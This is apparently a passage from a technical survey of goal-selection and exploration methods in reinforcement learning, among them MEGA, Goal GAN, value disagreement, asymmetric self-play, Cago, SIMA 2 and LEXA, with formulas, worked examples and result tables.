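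Sampling goals evenly can still be a slow way to explore. Suppose an agent knows 100 equally sized regions, and only five of them border unexplored territory. If it draws its goals evenly, it will head for the border in 5% of episodes. In *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) therefore distinguish between the goals an agent pursues and the range of goals it needs to master. With relabelling, the agent can learn about any goal from any stored transition, so it should pursue whichever goals most improve its record, even if that makes the pursued goals very uneven.

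MEGA is designed to maximise the entropy of all the goals the agent has achieved so far. If p(g) is the share of those achieved goals that lie at g, one more visit to g changes the entropy roughly in proportion to −log p(g), apart from a constant that is the same for every goal. For goals with shares of 90%, 9% and 1%, −log p is about 0.15, 3.5 and 6.6 bits. If the agent reliably reaches the goals it aims for, the best choice is therefore always the rarest one. Skew-Fit would behave the same way in the limit as α goes to negative infinity.

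Before each episode, MEGA draws 100 candidates from the goals the agent has already achieved. To estimate how common each one is, it places a small bell curve on each of 10,000 stored goals and adds the curves together. It discards the candidates that the value function rates as out of reach and sets the least common of the rest as the goal. Each time the agent achieves the goal during the episode, MEGA raises the chance of random actions by 10 percentage points, so that the agent explores the surrounding area instead of stopping.

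The threshold for discarding candidates changes with the agent's recent success. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step on which it is not at its goal, so a value of −3 corresponds to roughly three steps. The threshold starts at −3, loosens by 1 whenever the agent has achieved more than 70% of its last ten practice goals, and tightens by 1 when it has achieved fewer than 30%. Pitis and colleagues found that this filter usually made no difference, though it sometimes prevented training from breaking down in a block-stacking task.

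When the user's goals are known, a variant called OMEGA gradually switches to practising them. It picks one of the user's goals with probability 1/max(D − 3, 1), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly the record covers those goals. While the record completely misses some of them, D is infinite and OMEGA explores exactly as MEGA does. Once D falls to 4, it practises only the user's goals.

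Pitis and colleagues tested both versions on four tasks with distant goals:

- In a 10-by-10 maze, MEGA and OMEGA reached the target area within about 2,000 episodes of 50 steps. None of the other goal-selection rules solved the maze within a million steps.
- A simulated four-legged robot had to walk around a U-shaped corridor. Only MEGA, OMEGA and a rule that favoured goals of intermediate difficulty succeeded.
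- A robot arm had to lift a box at least 20 cm above the table. Ordinary hindsight experience replay failed at this height.
- A robot arm had to stack two blocks. MEGA and OMEGA learned this without demonstrations or a hand-designed sequence of easier tasks.

All the selection rules in these comparisons used the same underlying agent. One rule sampled achieved goals with weight 1/p, much as Skew-Fit does with α = −1. It explored too slowly because most of its goals lay well inside the known area. This is good evidence that concentrating on the frontier speeds up exploration.

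Comparisons with previously published results are less informative because the earlier agents also used different learning algorithms. On the maze, MEGA was almost 100 times faster than the best earlier result, which took about 7.5 million steps. On the corridor, it was roughly ten times faster. But on a smaller corridor, even plain hindsight experience replay learned more than 1,000 times faster than an earlier goal-setting method, which Pitis and colleagues attribute mainly to off-policy learning and relabelling.

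The test goals in these experiments were far away but not held out of training. Even while pursuing its own goals, the agent relabelled 20% to 30% of its training transitions with goals from the user's distribution. The results therefore show that MEGA can gather the experience needed to reach a known but distant target. Pitis and colleagues suggest that its wider experience would also help if the user's goals changed, but they did not test this.

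Seeking rare states can also lead an agent away from anything useful. In the stacking task, blocks could fall off the table, and MEGA began to choose positions on the floor as goals. These positions were rare and hard to reach again, and MEGA's performance on the actual task became unstable after about 5 million steps. OMEGA avoided this by returning to the user's goals. Pitis and colleagues warn that an agent without such a constraint might set itself unsafe goals.

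Whether a state counts as rare also depends on how the agent describes it. MEGA's goals were positions in two to six dimensions that people had chosen as relevant to the task. If the goals were raw camera images instead, a flickering screen could keep supplying rare images that don't help the robot learn to move anything. A learned latent space might reduce this problem, but stretching one of its dimensions would still change which states appear rare. Pitis and colleagues left open whether MEGA would work in such a space. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds on the idea of favouring rarely visited states, with a method that behaves much like MEGA but chooses its intermediate goals differently.

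### Visiting every rewarded state

Goal coverage has a different meaning in *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Saket and Raghuveer, 2025). Certain states in the environment give a reward of 1 and all others give 0. The agent does not know in advance which states are rewarded, and its policy receives no goal as input. It should collect as much reward as possible while spreading its visits across all the rewarded states. A conventional agent may find one rewarded state and keep returning to it, which would be a drawback in a search for stable molecules, for example, where the user wants many different answers.

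Let d(s) be the share of time the agent spends in state s, with earlier steps counting for more. Singh and colleagues maximise

Z = Σ_s [ d(s) − d(s)² / 2 ]

where the sum covers only the rewarded states. If there are two of them and the agent spends all its time in one, Z is 0.5. Dividing the time equally raises Z to 0.75. Time spent in unrewarded states adds nothing, whereas methods that encourage novelty everywhere may favour those states too.

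Their algorithm builds a mixture of policies and picks one at random for each episode. In each round, it estimates d(s), how often the current mixture visits each rewarded state s, and changes that state's reward to 1 − d(s), so rarely visited states earn more. It then trains a new policy on the stored data and adds it to the mixture. Singh and colleagues prove that the mixture approaches the best possible Z as rounds accumulate, up to errors from limited data and imperfect learning.

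Singh and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulated control tasks with five to ten rewarded regions each, averaging over seven runs. They measured the discounted reward and two indicators of how evenly the agent visited the rewarded regions, one based on entropy and the other on squared visit frequencies. The algorithm matched the best of four alternatives on reward and also achieved high diversity. They did not compare it with Skew-Fit or MEGA, or measure success on requested goals. An agent trained this way may visit all ten rewarded positions equally often, but a user cannot send it to a particular one.

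## Proposing goals at the edge of the agent's ability

A rarely visited state is not always worth practising, because the agent may already reach it reliably or may have reached it once by a fluke it cannot repeat. Other methods therefore choose goals by how well the agent performs on them, favouring goals that it reaches only some of the time or on which it is improving.

The argument for proposing goals at the edge of the agent's ability is that the agent learns little from a sparse reward if every attempt at a goal fails. If it reaches a goal once in 1,000 tries on average, 50 attempts have a 95% chance of all failing. It learns just as little from a goal it almost never misses. If the probability of success is p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 and is zero when p is 0 or 1. Relabelling weakens this argument, because a failed attempt still provides successful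 examples for the states the agent did reach.

### Goals of intermediate difficulty

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, count a goal g as suitable for practice if

R_min ≤ P(the policy reaches g within T steps) ≤ R_max

They set the limits at 0.1 and 0.9, and found that any lower limit below 0.25 and any upper limit above 0.75 gave much the same results. Their method, Goal GAN, uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into candidate goals and a discriminator learns to judge them. Each round has four steps:

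1. The algorithm takes two-thirds of its practice goals from the generator and one-third from a store of earlier goals, so that the policy does not forget them.
2. The policy trains on these goals.
3. The algorithm labels each goal by the share of attempts that succeeded.
4. The discriminator learns to separate goals of intermediate difficulty from the rejected goals and the generator's output, and the generator learns to produce goals that the discriminator accepts.

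Nearly all goals are too hard for an untrained policy, so the generator starts by imitating the states that this policy happens to visit.

In simulation, a four-legged robot had to reach any position on an open floor or in a U-shaped corridor. Over ten runs, Goal GAN learned faster than uniform sampling and two earlier goal-setting methods. Only about 20% of its practice goals had the intended difficulty, but it performed nearly as well as a far less efficient version that tested random goals and kept only the suitable ones. A variant that trained the generator on every attempted goal, regardless of difficulty, learned more slowly, which is direct evidence that selecting goals by difficulty helps.

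Goal GAN also helped when the agent couldn't reach most of the goal space. In one test, a moving point could reach 20% of a two-dimensional space, and this fraction shrank rapidly as the researchers added dimensions. Uniform sampling then used most of its attempts on unreachable goals, and its performance fell much more than Goal GAN's.

Florensa and colleagues assume that a policy trained on enough goals in one area will interpolate to the other goals in that area, and will occasionally reach goals just outside it. They spread their test goals over the same area where the agent practised, so the results show how quickly it mastered that area but do not measure transfer to a separate one.

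Labelling is also slow, because the agent must attempt a goal several times to estimate its success rate. The version of Goal GAN in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) labels goals with a learned success predictor.

### Learning progress and value disagreement

Baranes and Oudeyer's robots used a different signal, learning progress, which is the recent change in competence. A later method, ALP-GMM, compares the reward from each attempt with that from an earlier attempt at a neighbouring goal. It then fits a mixture of bell curves to find where the differences are large. It ignores the sign of the difference, so the agent also practises goals it is getting worse at.

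An agent's progress on a goal is harder to measure than its success rate. If the agent reaches the goal half the time, an estimate of its success rate from 20 attempts has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 16 points, which is enough to hide a real improvement of 10 points.

Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, avoid repeated attempts by training several value functions on separately drawn batches of the same experience. Before each episode, the algorithm draws candidate goals uniformly from the goal space and computes δ(g), the standard deviation of the value functions' estimates for each goal. It then picks goal g with probability

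C(g) = δ(g) / Σ δ(g′)

where the sum covers all the candidates. The estimates should agree on goals that the agent always reaches and on goals that it never reaches, and differ on those it has only begun to reach.

In a maze with 50-step episodes and a reward of −1 for each step the agent is not at the goal, three value functions might give −3, −3 and −4 for a nearby goal, −49, −50 and −50 for a distant one, and −15, −30 and −45 for one at the frontier. If these are the only candidates, the frontier goal has about a 93% chance of being selected.

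Zhang and colleagues compared this method with uniform sampling and several learning-progress rules on 13 robot-manipulation tasks and three mazes, using five seeds. The method learned fastest on most of them, although uniform sampling with relabelling was competitive on some. In the mazes, the goals it preferred moved outward as the policy improved, and three value functions worked as well as ten.

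On the two four-legged robot tasks from the Goal GAN experiments, value disagreement learned much faster than Goal GAN, but so did uniform sampling with relabelling. Goal GAN's original algorithm used neither relabelling nor off-policy learning, so much of its disadvantage is probably unrelated to how it chooses goals.

### Where rarity and difficulty choose differently

The table gives invented figures for a tabletop robot arm. Success rates refer to deliberate attempts, and "rare" means fewer than 100 past visits.

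| Goal | Past visits | Success rate earlier | Success rate now | Rare? | Intermediate difficulty? | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in the middle of the table | 5,000 | 98% | 98% | No | No | None |
| Cup balanced on a narrow block | 1,000 | 25% | 45% | No | Yes | 20 points |
| Dropped die showing an even number | 1,000 | 50% | 50% | No | Yes | None |
| Drawer open by 1 cm | 20 | 95% | 95% | Yes | No | None |
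| Drawer fully open | 20 | 10% | 40% | Yes | Yes | 30 points |
| Cup hanging from the drawer handle | 1 | 0% | 0% | Yes | No | None |

All three criteria favour the fully open drawer, a typical frontier goal. Rarity also favours the slightly open drawer, which the agent has already mastered, and ranks the hanging cup highest, although MEGA's filter might discard the cup as out of reach. The difficulty rule keeps selecting the balanced cup, even though the agent has visited it 1,000 times.

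The difficulty rule keeps proposing the die goal even though practice can't improve the result. Learning progress avoids this problem, and value disagreement should too, because after 1,000 visits the value functions should have settled on similar estimates. Difficulty and learning progress share another weakness. They leave out a goal with no successes, such as the hanging cup, until practice on other goals makes it reachable.

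In Pitis and colleagues' tests, MEGA solved both the U-shaped corridor and the maze, while the rule favouring intermediate difficulty solved the corridor but not the maze. Choosing rare goals, as MEGA does, may work better in mazes because the rarest positions there are usually the farthest from the start.

### Setting a goal by reaching it

A difficulty rule still needs a supply of candidate goals, some of which may be infeasible. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) obtains candidate goals from a second policy, Alice, which acts for a while and then stops. In the "repeat" version, the environment resets and another policy, Bob, has to reach the state where Alice stopped. In the "reverse" version, Bob starts where Alice stopped and has to restore the original state. Alice's actions show that a repeat goal is feasible,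 but a reverse goal is guaranteed to be feasible only if the environment is reversible.

If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

R_A = c · max(0, t_B − t_A) and R_B = −c · t_B

where c is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, t_B is set to the steps that Alice left unused. Suppose an episode allows 30 steps and Alice stops after 5. Alice earns nothing if Bob also needs 5 steps, 7c if Bob needs 12, and 20c if Bob fails. If Alice takes 14 steps and Bob fails, Alice earns only 2c. The most profitable goals are therefore the simplest ones that Bob cannot reach.

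Sukhbaatar and colleagues show where this training should lead in a small deterministic world with policies stored in tables. Suppose neither policy can improve while the other stays the same. Alice must then earn zero, because a positive reward would mean that Bob took longer than necessary and could improve. Bob must also take the shortest route between every pair of states, since otherwise Alice could earn a reward by taking a shorter one. The argument requires starting states that cover the whole world, and it does not prove that training reaches this point.

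In a grid world with a light switch, a key and a door, Alice's tasks progressed from involving one object to two and then three. Self-play helped Bob learn a separate task, reaching a flag behind the door, in fewer episodes. However, Sukhbaatar and colleagues did not count the self-play episodes, so their result shows that Bob needed less practice on the target task, not less experience in total.

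Another experiment varied how often the light was off at the start of self-play. The flag task always began in the dark, so Bob had to turn the light on. Bob learned the task much faster when self-play had given him practice at turning the light on, but the benefit was smaller when he had mostly practiced turning it off, so self-play helped to the extent that it resembled the flag task.

### Self-play on unseen manipulation tasks

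In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained Bob entirely through self-play, using a simulated robot arm with objects scattered on a table. Alice moves the objects for a fixed number of steps, and their final arrangement becomes the goal. The episode ends if nothing has moved or an object has fallen off the table. Otherwise, Bob starts from Alice's initial state and must place every object within 4 cm and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its goal position and orientation.

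Alice earns 1 point for a valid goal and 5 more if Bob fails, but loses 3 if an object ends up outside the permitted area. Bob earns 1 point for each object in place and 5 more for completing the arrangement. An episode contains up to five goals, each building on the last. In 20% of games, the policies face earlier versions of each other.

Every goal also comes with a demonstration. When Bob fails, the algorithm relabels Alice's trajectory as an attempt at that goal and trains Bob to copy the actions. It skips goals that Bob reached, because Alice may have reached them inefficiently. It also limits how far each update can change Bob's policy.

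Plappert and colleagues first tested Bob on pushing, flipping, picking up and stacking, using one or two blocks. Bob learned all four tasks, although none had been written into the training goals. Policies trained directly on these tasks made no progress without a curriculum, and even the most elaborate hand-designed curriculum did not teach them to pick up or stack blocks.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of goal choice, because the other policies had no demonstrations to copy. Without copying, Bob failed every test task in self-play. Setting one goal per episode instead of five made learning much slower and less stable, while removing the limit on updates or the filter on demonstrations had smaller effects. The ablations are therefore evidence that the gains come from combining goals with demonstrations.

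The block tests may also have been less novel than they appear. Their goals were held out only in the sense that nobody had deliberately included them in training. Alice lifted blocks and built towers during training, so Bob had probably practised some similar goals.

In a larger and harder test of generalisation, Bob trained with up to ten varied objects, using 256 GPUs per policy, and then faced objects absent from training. The tasks included setting a table, standing dominoes in a curve and solving a seven-piece puzzle. Bob did reasonably well on many tasks without further training, but struggled to trap rolling balls and to fit curved pieces into a rainbow. It also learned only part of the ordering needed for tall stacks, and did not generalise to an arbitrary number of blocks.

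Self-play also requires Bob to start exactly where Alice started, which is easy in a simulator but difficult with a real table of objects.

### Estimating ability along a demonstration

Human or scripted demonstrations can also provide feasible goals, but a training method still needs a way to choose how far along a demonstration to set each goal. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Cago, which counts how often the agent has come close to each state in a demonstration. It takes the last state with at least a set number of visits, such as 100, as the limit of the agent's ability. It then picks a goal at random from a window around that state, extending for example 10% of the demonstration's length in each direction.

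If step 80 of a 200-step demonstration is the last with 100 visits, Cago picks the goal from steps 60 to 100. It takes a high visit count as evidence that the agent can reach a state, whereas MEGA pursues states with low counts. Cago's counts never decrease, so its estimate of how far the agent can get cannot fall if the agent forgets how to reach a state.

Once the agent reaches its goal or runs out of time, a second policy trained to imitate the demonstrations takes over and explores further. Cago uses the resulting data to train a world model, in which the main policy practises. At test time, another network predicts the final goal from the current observation.

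Duan and colleagues compared Cago with Dreamer, the world-model method on which it builds, and with PEG, which chooses goals for exploration. Dreamer always pursued the final state of a demonstration. The success rates are averages over five runs:

| Task | Cago | PEG | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a bottle with a stick | 99% | 76% | 68% |
| Remove a nut from a peg | 80% | 4% | 2% |
| Turn a pen in a robotic hand | 82% | 54% | 52% |

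Some of this gain comes from the exploring policy, but goal choice matters too. In ablations on the same three tasks, performance dropped significantly when Cago kept the exploring policy but always used the final state as the goal, or advanced its goals on a fixed schedule.

Cago trained on only ten demonstrations for each of these tasks. It then succeeded from 98.2%, 80.6% and 82.4% of 500 new starting states, almost exactly the rates in the table. These results show that Cago had not merely memorised its demonstrations, but they give little evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar tasks, because only the configurations were new. Training also requires resetting the environment to the start of a demonstration, though Duan and colleagues argue that movable parts need not match exactly.

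### Tasks proposed by foundation models

A foundation model, trained on broad data such as internet text and images, can propose tasks in words without a hand-built goal space. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) used Google's Gemini model to propose tasks. The agent, also called SIMA 2, is itself a version of Gemini, trained to play three-dimensional games from the screen with a keyboard and mouse.

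One Gemini model proposes instructions that the agent can probably carry out from its current position. Another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts. The first model can also use these results to focus on the agent's weak skills, so it can choose tasks by difficulty. By contrast, SOAR (Zhou and colleagues) picks the feasible task that the robot has tried least.

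SIMA 2's original training excluded two games, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. Before practicing on any self-proposed tasks, SIMA 2 beat its predecessor by more than 10% in both games and completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories. This ability transferred from its training on other games.

The agent then practised in ASKA. It initially succeeded at less than a quarter of the tasks on a fixed list, but eventually passed the threshold on all of them. Its average score also rose above that of experienced human players. The same Gemini-based scorer was used for training and testing, so some of the improvement could come from learning what the scorer rewards. When Gemini also proposed the tasks, the agent learned to use ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu. Given human instructions, it then got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2, building a shelter within an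 hour.

A further experiment measured transfer to environments the agent had not practised in. The agent directed its own practice in urban scenes generated by Genie 3, a world model that produces interactive environments, and the team also tested it in natural scenes. Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones. The tasks were mainly about navigation, and the team did not compare different ways of choosing them. The result therefore supports self-scored practice across varied scenes, but does not show that proposing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability caused the transfer.

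Newer systems adapt the environment as well as the task. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a coding agent writes 3D worlds and adjusts their difficulty to the learner's performance, which improved results in unfamiliar settings without further training. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a robot model retrained on its own successful attempts. The retrained model succeeded in 60% of real trials on a two-armed robot it had never trained on, while the original model succeeded in none.

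These gains are not yet reliable. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) adapted current self-improvement methods to a set of video games with 500 test tasks and gave the agents no demonstrations or examples of the tasks. No method consistently improved performance across all the games.

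## Exploring in a world model, then practising what was found

Skew-Fit and MEGA can bring an agent to the edge of the states it has reached, but they depend on random actions and missed goals to take it further. Mendonca and colleagues' agent, LEXA (Latent Explorer Achiever), uses a separate policy to explore further. It trains two policies, an explorer and an achiever, inside one world model. The explorer receives no goal and looks for situations about which the model is still uncertain. The achiever is a goal-conditioned policy that practises reaching images from the replay buffer.

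LEXA's practice goals are real camera images, not imagined ones. The world model imagines the path to a new state. Suppose the explorer finds in imagination that pulling a cabinet handle leads to states where the model's predictions are uncertain. The robot then pulls the real handle, and the open cabinet can become a practice goal only once the camera has recorded it.

### Finding states the model is uncertain about

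LEXA's world model, a recurrent state-space model, works with compact states instead of images. Each state s_t combines a memory that carries information across many steps with a random part that covers what the memory leaves uncertain. A prediction network forecasts s_t from the previous state and action alone, while an inference network also uses the current camera image. Training brings their outputs closer together and rewards accurate reconstruction of the image. The prediction network can then produce chains of imagined steps without camera images. It doesn't have to generate images for those steps either, so it can produce many chains in parallel.

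To find out where the model lacks data, LEXA trains K additional small networks, called an ensemble, to predict the next latent from the current state. These networks start with different random weights, so they tend to agree where training data is plentiful and to differ elsewhere. The explorer's reward is the variance of their predictions, averaged over the N dimensions of the latent:

r_explore(s_t) = (1/N) Σ_n Var_k [ f(s_t, θ_k) ]_n

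Here f(s_t, θ_k) is the prediction of network k, which has weights θ_k, and n is the dimension. Suppose there are three networks and two dimensions. If the networks predict 0, 1 and 2 for one dimension and all predict 1 for the other, the variances are 2/3 and 0, and the reward is 1/3. If they agree on both dimensions, the reward is zero.

As with value disagreement, the signal fades once the networks have been trained on enough examples of a random outcome, such as a coin toss. A reward for prediction error would keep leading the agent back to such outcomes.

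The explorer learns from imagined chains with Dreamer's training algorithm, which counts later rewards as well as immediate ones, so it can learn to pass through familiar states to reach unfamiliar ones. Mendonca and colleagues contrast this with methods that reward novelty only after the agent has found it, where the agent must reach a new state by chance before it can learn to return. The explorer's forecasts are least reliable in the states it seeks out, but a wrong forecast does limited harm because the real episode supplies the data that corrects it.

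### Practising on recorded images

LEXA repeats the following steps throughout training:

1. The world model trains on the replay buffer.
2. The explorer trains on imagined chains to maximise disagreement.
3. The achiever trains on imagined chains to reach images drawn from the buffer.
4. If the achiever's reward uses a learned distance, the distance network trains on the achiever's imagined chains.
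5. The explorer acts in the real environment, and its experience goes into the buffer.
6. The achiever pursues an image drawn uniformly from the buffer in the real environment, and this experience goes into the buffer too.

The two policies collect equal amounts of real data. After training, the user supplies a goal image and only the achiever acts.

The achiever does not need relabelling, because LEXA can start from a recorded state and imagine how the current policy would pursue any recorded image. It takes starting states and goals from the same batch of stored trajectories, which gives a mixture of near and distant goals. Real attempts are still important, because the world model may be wrong along the routes the achiever tends to take.

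Unlike Skew-Fit, LEXA does not correct for how often a state appears in the buffer. Its goals become more varied because the explorer keeps adding unfamiliar states, but a state recorded only once is still rarely chosen as a practice goal.

### Two ways to measure closeness

Mendonca and colleagues tested two rewards for the achiever. One is the cosine similarity between the current state and the goal state s_g, which the model infers from the goal image:

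r(s_t, g) = (s_t · s_g) / (‖s_t‖ ‖s_g‖)

This equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. It suits tasks where the robot must adopt a particular posture, because the robot directly controls most of what the camera sees. In a scene with objects, however, it favours matching the arm's position over moving the objects, as pixel distance also does.

The other reward is based on temporal distance, the number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. A network d learns this from pairs of states in the same imagined chain. For two states k steps apart, the target is k/H, where H is the greatest distance within a chain. The achiever's reward is then

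r(s_t, g) = −d(s_t, g)

with d comparing the image features predicted for s_t with those of the goal. An arm can cross the table in a few steps, so a misplaced arm costs little, while a misplaced block costs more because moving it takes longer. The choice of distance thus affects which parts of the goal image the agent tries to match.

States in one chain are never more than H steps apart, so these pairs alone would not teach the network what to output for distant goals. LEXA therefore makes 10% of the training pairs from images in different trajectories and labels them with the maximum distance, 1. By comparison, if H is 15, two states three steps apart in the same chain have a target of 0.2. The maximum-distance label can be wrong, because two trajectories can pass through the same place.

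The network estimates how long the current achiever takes, which may be much longer than necessary. As the achiever improves, the estimates should approach the length of the shortest path.

### Results on robots and a kitchen

Mendonca and colleagues built a benchmark that they say has 40 goal images, although their per-task results cover 44. The goals are body poses for a simulated two-legged walker and quadruped, arrangements of two blocks and two bins for a robot arm, and changes to objects in a simulated kitchen. The agents trained without rewards or goal images from the test. An attempt succeeded only if the goal was met at the last step, and in the kitchen the robot also had to leave the other objects undisturbed.

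Besides Skew-Fit, the comparison included DDL, which learns a temporal distance; DIAYN, which learns distinguishable skills and picks one to match the goal image; and GCSL, which imitates actions that previously led to a goal. The table gives success rates, averaged over the goals in each environment, from experiments with three seeds.

| Method | Uses LEXA's explorer | Kitchen | Bins | Quadruped | Walker |
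|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA, temporal distance | Yes | 37.5% | 69.4% | 31.4% | 36.7% |
| LEXA, cosine similarity | Yes | 6.0% | 45.8% | 56.1% | 73.1% |
| DDL | No | 0% | 35.4% | 22.5% | 40.0% |
| DIAYN | Yes | 0% | 13.7% | 13.8% | 0.3% |
| GCSL | Yes | 0% | 7.9% | 15.8% | 1.1% |
| Skew-Fit | No | 0.2% | 15.8% | 5.5% | 0.01% |

LEXA scored highest in all four environments, but only when it used the better of its two rewards, temporal distance or cosine similarity, in each one. Its average score is 59% with the better reward in each environment, 44% with temporal distance throughout, and 45% with cosine similarity throughout. A user who doesn't know in advance which reward suits the task should expect the lower figures.

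On the easier pushing and lifting tasks from the Skew-Fit experiments, LEXA with temporal distance ended closer to the goal than Skew-Fit. Its average distance from the goal was 2.3 cm in pushing, less than half of Skew-Fit's, and 1.4 cm in lifting, only 0.4 cm better. The small difference in lifting suggests that a separate explorer matters less when simpler methods already find the relevant states.

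### Separating exploration from learning

The large gap between LEXA and Skew-Fit is weak evidence about exploration, because the two agents also learn differently and only LEXA has a world model. The other methods help separate these effects.

DDL used LEXA's world model but not its explorer. Skew-Fit had no separate explorer either, yet DDL reached 40% of the walker goals and Skew-Fit almost none, so most of that gap must come from how the agents learned. DDL also did slightly better on the walker than LEXA with temporal distance. But in the kitchen, DDL failed on every goal, while LEXA succeeded on 37.5%. The explorer seems to matter most when the robot has to discover what it can do with objects.

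DDL also trained its distance network on recorded data instead of imagined chains, so the comparison with LEXA is not perfectly controlled. When Mendonca and colleagues made the same change to LEXA in the bins environment, overall success fell only slightly, although imagined data was important for the hardest tasks.

An explorer alone is not enough. GCSL and DIAYN both received data from LEXA's explorer, yet neither exceeded 16% success in any environment. Without that data, GCSL learned nothing. Mendonca and colleagues suspect that the explorer's data was too diverse for GCSL to imitate.

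The most direct test removed LEXA's separate explorer and left the rest of the agent in place. Without it, the agent failed to discover the more interesting tasks in the bins environment and performed worse on most goals. This is good evidence that the explorer widened the range of goals the achiever could practise, but Mendonca and colleagues ran the test in only one of the four environments.

They also recorded how often agents happened to satisfy a test goal while exploring. In the kitchen and bins, LEXA did this much more often than Skew-Fit on tasks involving several objects. Success on the benchmark is therefore limited evidence that an agent can reach unfamiliar goals, because the test images were kept out of training but the agent could still visit the states they show. For example, LEXA could move a kettle and open a cabinet to match one image, but if it had already made both changes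 in one exploratory episode, the goal was rare rather than a new combination of changes.

### Explorers since LEXA

Ensemble disagreement is still used, for example in *InDRiVE (2025)*, to train a world model for driving before the agent receives any task. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 exploration rewards in agents based on DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. The results suggest that ensemble disagreement is a good choice, though not clearly the best. As in LEXA, one policy explored and others learned the tasks, but the task policies received rewards instead of goal images.

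In one set of experiments, agents explored without a task and then had a fixed amount of practice on one. Keller and colleagues measured the improvement over agents that had only the practice, on a scale where full training on the task scores 100. Averaged over nine settings, exploring with ensemble disagreement added 19.8 points. Proto-RL, which rewards agents for being far from similar recorded states, added 25.8. Rewarding prediction error added 17.7, so ensemble disagreement, a more careful estimate of uncertainty, had only a small advantage over it.

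Keller and colleagues also tested agents in LEXA's kitchen, giving each a million steps of exploration. One of the 24 rewards led to 100% success at opening the microwave, but none led to a policy that could open the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL had any success with the bottom burner (20%). The final success rates don't show whether the explorers never opened the cabinet or the task policies failed to learn from the episodes in which they did. Either way, a newer world model and a wide choice of explorers did not produce a successful policy for every task in a small kitchen.

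Novel observations are also not always useful. In a grid world, *From Curiosity to Competence (2025)* found that a Dreamer agent rewarded for gaining information rarely visited the goals, even though its observations were highly varied. Some later explorers therefore restrict where they look. *SENSEI (2025)* combines disagreement with a foundation model's judgement of how interesting a scene is:

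r_explore = r_interest + β · r_disagreement

The weight β is small until the agent reaches a sufficiently interesting state, and then increases, so the agent heads for somewhere worth exploring before it concentrates on novelty.

Other agents explore near examples of the task. Cago, Duan and colleagues' method, borrows LEXA's temporal-distance reward but replaces the curious explorer with one that imitates demonstrations. In ablations on three tasks, they found that this explorer was crucial for fast learning. The agent in *Beyond Conservatism (2026)* also learns from expert behaviour. Its explorer controls 150 steps of each 500-step training episode, and the explorer's training accounts for whether the main policy can recover from the states the explorer reaches. As in LEXA, only the main policy acts at test time.

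*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization (2026)* goes further and replaces the trained explorer with a tree search guided by uncertainty. It argues that training a policy to maximise novelty may be inherently inefficient on the hardest problems.

### Gaps in the world model

An explorer that relies on a learned model can inherit the model's blind spots. Networks trained on the same limited data may all make the same mistake and so agree on a wrong prediction. In *World Action Verifier*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that signals such as disagreement are least reliable in underexplored regions, where the agent needs them most.

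Their method starts from possible outcomes instead. A generator trained on video proposes several future scenes, and an inverse model works out which action could lead to each. The world model then predicts the result of each action. The agent tries the action whose predicted result differs most from the proposed scene, since either the model or the proposal must be wrong. In simulated robot tasks with new objects and interactions, policies trained with the resulting world models performed about 22% better than those trained with the alternatives, after adapting to 200 trajectories from the new setting. However, in the robot experiments the method chose data from trajectories that other policies had already recorded, so the results are evidence that it can identify useful data, but they did not test whether it can find new states by itself.

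Gaps in the data also affect the achiever, because it learns from whatever consequences the model predicts. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained world models on expert recordings of one task and tested them on another in the same environment. In one training task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. When the expert is far from the block, it nearly always moves towards it, so a model can predict the next scene well while largely ignoring the action it receives. The model performed poorly on the test task, which was to avoid the block. The training data contained similar positions and movements, but seldom in the combinations the new task required.

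Nam and colleagues then gave some models the true positions of the objects, so the models didn't have to interpret images. Planning still worked when the agent only had to move through free space, but got worse when it had to handle objects. In those cases, prediction errors often grew 10 to 1,000 times larger. An explorer that tries many actions in each place should weaken the link between states and actions that misled these models. The experiments did not test this, because all the training data came from experts.

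*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) compares sources of data for a world model trained on 200 simulated tasks and tested on ten others. The researchers collected 50 trajectories for each new task, retrained the model on them and used it to plan. Their curiosity reward was the amount a predicted latent changed when the model decoded it into an image and encoded it again. This change tends to be large where the model lacks data.

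| Extra data from the new tasks | Average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

The averages use only three test episodes per task, so small differences may not be meaningful. Even so, data collected through curiosity gave more than half of the improvement from expert data, without anyone demonstrating the tasks. With data from random actions, the planner performed worse than with no extra data. Hansen and Wang point out that planning for a task mostly tests the model's accuracy in the small part of the environment that the task involves, so data from elsewhere may improve the model without improving the score.

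## Choosing goals by simulating their consequences

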